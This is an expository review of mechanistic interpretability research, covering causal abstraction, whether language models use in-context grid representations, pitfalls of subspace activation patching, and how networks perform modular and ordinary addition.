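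Whether the circuit or the geometric description is more detailed depends on which descriptions one compares. The 150 average activations that trace Haiku's count curve in six dimensions contain 900 numbers. A circuit diagram in which the count and the width determine the space remaining, which determines the line break, leaves out all of them. But in the toy model of a boundary head, the geometric description was more abstract because it replaced a table of 144 weights between features with a single rotation.

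### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test whether one description is a correct simplification of the other, instead of ranking the two. Geiger and colleagues developed a general theory of such simplifications. They describe both the network and a simpler account of it as causal models, in which each variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules, most simply by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

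Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed model, here the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the network if

$$\tau\left(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\right) = \mathrm{Run}\left(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the map $\omega$ covers. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under the intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The map $\tau$ translates values in the network into values in the simple model, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. Researchers should therefore get the same result whether they intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

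A bijective translation is an exact transformation that changes the variables but keeps all the detail. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a model stores two binary inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes both inputs. Turning the axes back separates them. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that discards detail by assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of a simpler model and ignoring the rest. Only constructive abstraction moves to a higher level in the sense of leaving out detail.

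Line breaking gives a small example. Suppose that every line has at most 50 characters. Let $C$ be the number of characters so far, $R$ the number remaining, and $N$ the number that the next word needs, including the space before it. The simple model is

$$R = 50 - C, \qquad \text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{break} & \text{if } N > R \\ \text{no break} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the count is 42, eight characters remain on the line, so a ten-character word does not fit and the line breaks. Replacing the count with 35 leaves fifteen characters, and the word fits.

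Suppose also that the network appears to store $C$ in a subspace of an early layer and $R$ in a subspace of a later one. To make the matching change, researchers run the network on a second text with a count of 35 and copy only the count from it:

$$h' = h - Ph + Ph_{35}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $h_{35}$ is the one from the second text, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the count subspace. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The simple model abstracts the network only if the network now stops predicting a line break, and only if its later subspace now holds the value for 15 characters remaining. The same must be true of other interventions:

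| Intervention | Count | Remaining | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 8 | Break |
| Replace the count with 41 | 41 | 9 | Break |
| Replace the count with 40 | 40 | 10 | No break |
| Replace the count with 35 | 35 | 15 | No break |
| Replace only the number remaining with 15 | 42 | 15 | No break |
| Replace the count with 35 but hold the number remaining at 8 | 35 | 8 | Break |

Changing the count from 42 to 35 is an easy test. A network that always kept three characters spare would pass it, but would wrongly break the line at a count of 40, where the word just fits. Its output would match the simple model's on four of the five interventions in the table, a proportion of 0.8, which Geiger and colleagues call the interchange intervention accuracy. The score depends on which interventions researchers choose, and a test with only large changes to the count would have missed the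 error.

Haiku is unlikely to agree exactly with the simple model, since probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained after its first layer typically missed the count by about five characters. Their experiments are close to interchange interventions, but they replaced the count with an average over many texts instead of a value that the network produces for a particular input. The experiments still show that changing the count can change the line break as the simple model requires.

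Gurnee and colleagues describe four ways to read the count from an activation: from the activities of ten features, the activation's projection onto the six-dimensional subspace, the nearest point on the curve, or 150 probes. In the theory of causal abstraction, each is a candidate for the part of $\tau$ that gives $C$, and the rule $R = 50 - C$ is the same for all four. Features and curves therefore look more like rough translations of each other than like a lower and a higher level, and the simple model is more abstract than both.

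Researchers sometimes need geometry to find the variables of an algorithm in a network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a task in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network built by hand for this task, separate groups of neurons hold the two intermediate results. In a network that had learned the task, researchers could not find such groups. They found the two results only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, whose subspaces, rather than its neurons, match the steps of the algorithm.

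Restricting translations to rotations matters because sufficiently complicated translations can match a network to almost any algorithm. Most research on language models allows only linear translations, on the assumption that later parts of a model can easily use what a linear map can find.

### The object of explanation as a hypothesis

Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Larger feature dictionaries often split one feature into several, which researchers usually regard as a problem, but it is clearly a problem only if there is a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises or detecting deception. They still judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention,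 so one that predicts the wrong result of an intervention fails by their standard.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network already contains an idealised explanation of its behaviour, made up of its computations over learned representations. For them, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's; matching outputs are not enough. They also require an unbroken causal chain from input to output. A curve in one layer does not provide that chain, and a diagram that only names heads does not imply any activations to compare. The combined account of line breaking comes closer to meeting both requirements.

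They accept, however, that the best explanation depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a safety guarantee may need a much more precise one. A single underlying computation therefore does not imply a single best level of description.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to prefer a simple model even when a more complicated one fits better. Suppose a network for the task with two pairs wrongly treats one pair of different objects as identical. One could add this exception to the algorithm and get a perfect match. But the new algorithm would describe the network as working correctly, whereas the simpler one lets researchers say that the network misrepresented the pair and therefore gave the wrong answer. Similarly, when an inserted "@@" disrupts Haiku's line breaks, we can call the result a counting error only if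 we are willing to say that the model is counting.

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers often begin with neurons, features, heads or circuits because they have a method for studying them, and if the method gives good results, they tend to assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. This assumption is risky. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were selective on their own. But researchers have also changed the behaviour of artificial networks by manipulating single interpretable units, so population structure is not always the right choice either. Hu and colleagues recommend testing neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a curve should check whether a few heads or neurons are enough to explain the behaviour,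 and one who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same computation.

Their other principles set out what such tests need to establish:

- **Measurement:** The result of activation patching can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the output, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence.
- **Use:** A variable that a probe can read may still be a by-product.
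- **Role:** An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When researchers briefly silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits as well.
- **Organisation:** Researchers also need to know how the parts depend on each other. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one hemisphere recovered quickly after researchers silenced it. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover in time. Each hemisphere could therefore maintain the activity and help to restore the other.
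- **Stability:** Researchers should check what stays the same across models and conditions, and then reconsider the level they started with.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components implementing it changed. They also cite a study of separately trained sparse autoencoders, in which individual features varied but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. They report no new experiments and allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism.

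### When two accounts conflict

He and colleagues expect explanations at different levels to agree with and constrain each other, and they treat inconsistencies as a reason to investigate further. Evidence for a circuit explanation can therefore still count against a geometric one, and vice versa, even if the two belong to different levels. If they predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong or incomplete.

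In the toy model that chose between "is" and "are", an account based on the most visible direction would wrongly predict that removing that direction changes the verb. Calling the direction a higher-level property would not make the prediction true.

Conflicts are harder to notice when both accounts pass the obvious test. Suppose one researcher explains a line break directly by the position on the count curve, while another says the network uses the count to compute the number of characters remaining, which then determines the output. Both accounts predict that replacing a count of 42 with 35 will prevent the break. But if we replace the count while holding the number remaining at 8, the first account predicts no break and the second predicts a break. If the network has both this chain and a direct route from the count to the output, either result could occur, depending on which route is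 stronger, and both accounts would be incomplete.

Todd and colleagues ran similarly structured experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. When they copied the trained helix coordinates into the original model, very little of the improvement carried over. This is evidence against the idea that a better helix explains the improvement, at any level of explanation.

Two accounts can also avoid conflict because one makes no prediction about an intervention. A curve in layer 2 implies nothing about the effect of removing a head in layer 20. Causal abstraction allows for this, since $\omega$ need not cover every intervention on the network. But researchers can then easily save a failed account by declaring afterwards that the intervention was outside its scope. They can prevent this by stating, before they run the experiment, which interventions the account covers.

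## Whether the model uses the geometry that researchers find

A shape can be clear in the activations and still play no part in the model's behaviour. One recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a shape matters. As a language model reads a long list of words, its activations gradually form a map of how the words are connected. The researchers who found the map thought it helped the model continue the list. A reply argued that a simple circuit continues the list and produces the map as a by-product.

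### A map of sixteen words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving one word up, down, left or right at each step, and gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list of words. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word, and its accuracy was the total probability it gave to those neighbours.

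The researchers averaged the residual stream for each word over its recent appearances and ran PCA on the 16 averages. After enough of the walk, the first two components at layer 26 showed the grid, although nothing in the words' ordinary meanings suggests it. To follow this process they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues inferred that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because a common cause could have produced first the reorganisation and then the rise in accuracy.

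The researchers also considered whether the model merely copies neighbours from earlier in the list. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it answered perfectly about any word it had already seen once, or twice. Llama's accuracy followed a different curve, rising slowly and then quickly. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but a real copying mechanism could be unreliable at first and improve with repetition.

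Park and colleagues report a more direct test in their appendix. In the activation of the last word in the list, they changed only the coordinates on the first two principal components, setting them to the average for another word. If the model used these coordinates, it should continue from the other word's place on the grid. Its top prediction was a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the change and 16 per cent with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 68 per cent. They described the causal link as strong but incomplete.

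In another experiment, the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the calendar circle that the model had learned in training, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring, so the most visible shape was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

### The same behaviour from a circuit

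*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a blog post for a machine-learning conference, proposed that the model continues the walk by copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use this record to repeat a word that followed the current word earlier in the walk. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in a walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so a model can give valid answers by copying, without a map.

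Arditi reproduced the grid and an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Arditi then looked for two kinds of attention head: previous-token heads, which attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. All 1,024 heads were scored for both behaviours on random sequences that repeat once. Setting the outputs of the top 32 induction heads to zero cut accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid visible. Doing the same to the top 32 previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and removed the grid. With 32 random heads removed, accuracy was still about 0.85.

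The first result shows that the map is not enough by itself, since the model lost more than half its accuracy with the map still in place. It does not show whether intact induction heads use the map. The second result is harder to interpret because previous-token heads supply the information that induction heads need, so removing them should reduce accuracy whether the model relies on copying, the map or both.

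Without the induction heads, accuracy kept rising as the list got longer, so some other part of the model was still learning from the walk. But accuracy levelled off without the previous-token heads.

### How mixing neighbours produces a grid

Arditi also needed to explain why a copying circuit would produce a map. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. If previous-token heads add some of the previous word's vector at each position, then the average over all appearances of a word is roughly that word plus the average of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers each and a single mixing step:

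$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before this step and a clear grid after it.

A short calculation explains the result. Random vectors with this many entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so we can treat each as having length 1 and any two as having a dot product of 0. A word in the interior of the grid has four neighbours, so its mixed vector contains its own vector with weight 1 and each neighbour's with weight 1/4. The squared length is

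$$1 + 4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 1.25$$

If two interior words are adjacent, each one's vector appears with weight 1/4 in the other's mixture. They have no neighbours in common, so nothing else contributes to the dot product. Two diagonal interior words do not contain each other, but they have two neighbours in common:

$$\cos_{\text{adjacent}} = \frac{\tfrac14 + \tfrac14}{1.25} = 0.4 \qquad\qquad \cos_{\text{diagonal}} = \frac{2\left(\tfrac14\right)^2}{1.25} = 0.1$$

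The expected cosine is 0 for words that are not adjacent and share no neighbour. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, although the mixing step uses only immediate neighbours.

Mixing also strengthens gradual patterns and weakens jagged ones. Suppose one coordinate alternates between +1 and −1 across the grid, like the squares of a chessboard. Each word's neighbours then average to the opposite of its own value, so mixing cancels the pattern. A coordinate that rises gradually from left to right grows larger, because a word's neighbours on average have the same sign as the word itself. PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, so it finds left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns first.

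Park and colleagues noticed that their grids were narrower at the edges and attributed this to how often the walk visits each word. The formula also accounts for this narrowing, since in the mixing model the squared distance between a corner word and its neighbour is about 1.17, compared with 1.5 between adjacent interior words.

Individual activations in Llama also fit this account. For example, when "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane". The toy model shows that a grid can form without serving any purpose as a map, but it can't show whether later parts of Llama use the grid.

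Arditi acknowledged that the toy model is much simpler than a transformer. A real head passes the previous word's vector through a low-rank OV matrix, so it cannot add an exact copy. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only much later. In the conference abstract, Arditi wrote more cautiously that the reorganisation "may be a byproduct" of induction circuits.

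*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) had already developed a theory that may explain the delay. In its simplified transformer, each word's representation approaches a fixed vector as the list gets longer, and the error at position $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Early in the walk, a word's average depends heavily on which neighbours happened to come before it. Later layers repeat the averaging, which strengthens the smooth pattern. The theory assumes a generalised form of induction-head attention and does not explain where that attention comes from. Yang and colleagues found that this assumption covered more than 70 per cent of the attention connections in real models.

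### Removing the map

If the model did not use the grid at all, removing the grid's subspace should not affect accuracy. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested this in a small replication with ten prompts of 1,500 words each. Ransome used the same words and layout throughout and combined the principal components from ten earlier walks into one three-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while accuracy was 89.7 per cent after removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

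The result shows that something in the subspace matters, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only about 0.07 per cent of the activations' variance. The grid subspace contains far more, including some of the differences between words. Induction heads depend on the identity of the current word, so removing those differences might disrupt copying even if no part of the model uses the map.

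Ransome's combined ablations give some support to the possibility that the subspace contains useful information apart from the grid. Removing 32 heads that Ransome called "copy heads" reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. These may have been previous-token heads. Ransome said that Arditi destroyed the grid by ablating induction heads, but in Arditi's experiments only ablating previous-token heads did this, and Ransome's accuracy figures also match those for previous-token heads. If Ransome did remove those heads, the grid should already have been gone when the subspace ablation lowered accuracy further.

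Another of Ransome's measurements fits neighbour mixing well. Walks with the same words in the same layout produced grids in similar subspaces, but rearranging the words produced grids in almost unrelated subspaces. This would be expected if a word's position in activation space depends on its neighbours' vectors.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B lists that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, in some cases with the same 16 words in both. When a list contained equal amounts of each, PCA showed both graphs, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying local transitions would produce a single blend instead. Running Arditi's mixing step on the same combined walks would test that argument directly, since it is not obvious what shapes PCA would find in such a blend.

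The researchers also wrote pairs of prompts, one with a grid walk and one with a ring walk, that ended on the same word, and copied the last position's entire residual stream from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. Copying at layer 26 recovered 86 per cent of the difference between the model's preferences in the two prompts, and copying at layer 30 recovered almost all of it. The model even favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt.

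The last result could mean that the model had inferred the whole grid, but copying could also explain it. A grid walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 connections about 58 times on average. By the late layers, the residual stream from that prompt may already contain the neighbours that the induction heads have copied, and the intervention would transfer these too.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment used less information, adding only the average difference between grid and ring activations. This moved the model's preference 45 per cent of the way to the grid, while two kinds of control vector had almost no effect. The difference vector did little to promote specific neighbours that the ring prompt had not shown. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with some representation of the overall structure.

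Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how the grid arises with whether anything uses it. Previous-token heads are useful for copying, and they would mix neighbouring words even if no later part of the model read the resulting map. In that sense the grid could be accidental. But an induction head uses the trace of the previous word at each position to find where that word matches the current one, and the same trace pulls the averages into a grid. The model could therefore use the trace at each position without using the arrangement of all 16 words. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the arrangement while leaving each word's identity and the trace of its predecessor intact, which no intervention has done so far.

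### A map that the model can't apply

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model with a map of the grid can use it for more than finding neighbours, as a person could. They call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the model's response in a given context, and "inert" if it does not. The same map can therefore be deployable for one task and inert for another.

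In the first experiment, three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B had to predict the next word of a walk. The models usually gave a valid neighbour when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though the map was at least as clear in this case. A copying circuit would explain the difference, because an induction head responds to the current token, and the formatting tokens separate the end of the walk from the answer.

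The second experiment tested whether the models could use the layout itself. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as pairs of words in which the second is two steps below the first, and had to apply the rule to a new word. They were right about 40 per cent of the time on the 4 by 4 grid and generally did worse on larger grids. Some models got more than 75 per cent right when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The grid was also less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely inert in such tasks. The models' failures show that having a map is not enough, but the researchers did not remove the map to see whether it contributed to the successes.

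In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues improved performance on this kind of task by putting up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule and answer. The examples used the same type of grid but assigned the words to different places, so the model could not copy a word's position from them. Accuracy on moving two steps to the right rose in all three Qwen3 models the team examined in detail. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding solved examples without success, but used at most three.

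The examples moved the map to a different subspace but did not make it clearer. A probe that identified which words were neighbours worked equally well with and without the examples, and the normalised Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, because the map had moved.

Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map, retraining the probe and removing what it found 20 times to catch copies of the information. As a control, they erased random directions in a subspace of the same size, changing the activations by an equal amount. This is a stricter control than Ransome's. Erasing the map did more damage than the control, and the gap was larger when the prompt included solved examples. So the model can represent the grid equally well in two prompts but rely on it more in one of them. The researchers describe this reliance as partial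 and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers. Their control also does not rule out that erasing other task-relevant subspaces would do as much damage.

### Interventions that work through an unused route

Most of the evidence that models use the grid comes from interventions on subspaces. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, how such an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. To patch along a direction $v$, researchers replace one input's coordinate along it with another input's. If the model then gives the other input's answer, this seems to show that $v$ carries the relevant information.

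Their toy example is a network that outputs the number it receives. For an input $x$, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so only the third neuron contributes to it. The first is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

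| Run | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third neuron patched from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right answer although it does not change the third neuron. The disconnected neuron's activation differs by 4 between the inputs, and because $v$ gives the first two neurons equal weight, the patch adds 2 to each, which activates the dormant one. The patch thus creates a route from the first neuron to the output that the network never uses on its own.

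Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model is given text in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, and it should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier circuit research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about whether to avoid the first or the second name. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for a direction that carries this signal. Patching a direction they found in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference for the correct name, which would be strange if the MLP carried the signal.

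A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its effect was 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the preference, and was still 127.5 per cent without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it, so a signal cannot bypass the patch. They expect the problem to be common in MLPs. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so about three quarters of the directions in its neuron space have no effect on its output.

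Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Geiger had also co-written the paper they were answering. They showed that the third neuron in the toy network, which is obviously the right answer, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Patching along what remains of its direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, while the misleading direction does slightly better, with 2.6. When what remains is rescaled to length 1, both directions give 5. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network.

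Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from real models. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had made GPT-2 XL give one landmark's location as another's, using a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction fitted to one pair need not work on others. In the longer version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues defended the label "illusion" by arguing that a faithful direction should keep its effect when researchers patch only the part of it that can influence the output.

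The two groups disagree over the word, but neither regards the MLP direction as a good explanation of how GPT-2 chooses the name. Researchers can take both groups' criticisms into account by testing a direction on new examples and comparing a patch along that direction with a patch of the whole component.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extends the concern to any "hidden pathway", such as a neuron, direction or small circuit, that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention. This concern also applies to the grid. Park and colleagues avoided the problem with MLPs by working in the residual stream, but they gave one word the map coordinates of another and left the rest of its activation unchanged. Ordinary text may never produce such a combination. Their 57 per cent result shows that the coordinates can redirect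 the model's answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to find neighbours. Erasing the map is a better test of whether the model relies on it. Erasure can also produce unusual activations, so Matsutani and colleagues' comparison with an equally large change elsewhere is important.

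## Whether knowing the geometry reveals the circuit, and the reverse

Arithmetic is a good test of how much we can predict about a network's circuit from its activation geometry, and the reverse, because researchers have studied both on the same sums and can run a model on every possible problem. The simplest case is modular addition, where 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, as on a clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circles that small networks learn for this task as a robust regularity across many studies, but a network can add numbers on a circle in more than one way.

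### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small transformers that add modulo 59. These networks represent a number $a$ roughly as

$$E_a = \left(\cos wa,\; \sin wa\right), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, and the whole number $k$ sets how far around the circle each step goes. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with the vector (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with the vector (0, 1).

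In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer adds the angles by multiplying these coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For 10 and 3, the results are 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The vector (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. This requires multiplication, which attention can do because a head multiplies each vector it copies by a weight that depends on the input.

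When the researchers held all attention weights constant, the network could no longer multiply this way, but it still learned the task and its numbers still formed circles. It used a method they call the pizza algorithm, which averages the two vectors. For 10 and 3, this gives (0.25, 0.07), a midpoint at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195 degrees. The two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on. Taking absolute values does this, and ReLU neurons can compute them easily, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

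The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The clock gives every correct answer a score of 1. The pizza gives the correct answer 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 10 and 4, which are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores 0.

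Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, and divided that by how much it varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

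Knowing only that the numbers lie on circles would therefore not have revealed which algorithm the network used. Even interventions on the periodic structure leave much of the circuit unknown. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses such interventions to confirm that networks rely on a few periodic components for modular arithmetic in two synthetic languages, but it does not conclude that the two languages use the same frequencies or identical complete circuits.

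### Whether they are one mechanism

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

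A prime modulus such as 59 does not divide up like this, but a network can do something similar with circles. One circle in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network has $k = 17$, so adding 7 moves a number 7 × 17 = 119 steps, each 1/59 of a turn. That is two full turns plus one step, so 0 and 7 are neighbours. This circle barely distinguishes the correct answer from one that is 7 too high, scoring them 1 and 0.99. The other two main circles, with $k = 3$ and $k = 44$, score the wrong answer −0.62 and 0.19. If we ignore the pizza's extra factor, the wrong answer's total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found roughly this growth in trained networks of both kinds.

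This explains what the circles have in common, but the clock and the pizza differ in how they combine the two numbers within each circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined that step. They grouped the neurons of the first MLP layer by frequency and modelled the input to each neuron as $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where $\theta_a = wa$ and the two phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ belong to the neuron. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

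$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

All neurons in the group then depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. Over all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under these assumptions, the clock algorithm's circle of added angles cannot appear at this point in the network.

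The researchers then ran PCA on Zhong and colleagues' published clock network. In the frequency group they show, two components held more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of networks and used topology to count loops and enclosed spaces in the activations. A disc has neither, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Transformers with constant or ordinary attention mostly had discs in the first layer and moved towards circles later. Tori appeared mainly in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side.

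Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm. Their results are good evidence that the ordinary transformer is not a pure clock, but weaker evidence that the two kinds work identically. In the ordinary transformer, some neurons also contained a term that depends directly on $a + b$, so its attention does some of the multiplying that the clock requires. The two kinds also differed clearly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the output responds to each of the two inputs. Whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on how much detail an explanation has to keep. Either way, the geometry just after the attention layer revealed much more about the circuit than the circles in the embeddings did.

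### Adding 36 and 59 in a language model

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and researchers have described how they do it in three ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that each number lies on a generalised helix:

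$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

The matrix $C$ places these nine numbers in the residual stream: one for the size of $a$, and two for each of the four circles. If the model adds angles, the sum 36 + 59 works as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
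| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough on its own if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 180 degrees apart on the circle with period 2, so the shorter periods help the model avoid small errors.

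Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J by copying only its fitted values for one number into a run with a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the matching answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for copying the whole activation and 6.1 for copying the first nine principal components. In their account, eleven attention heads mostly carry the helices of the two numbers being added to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

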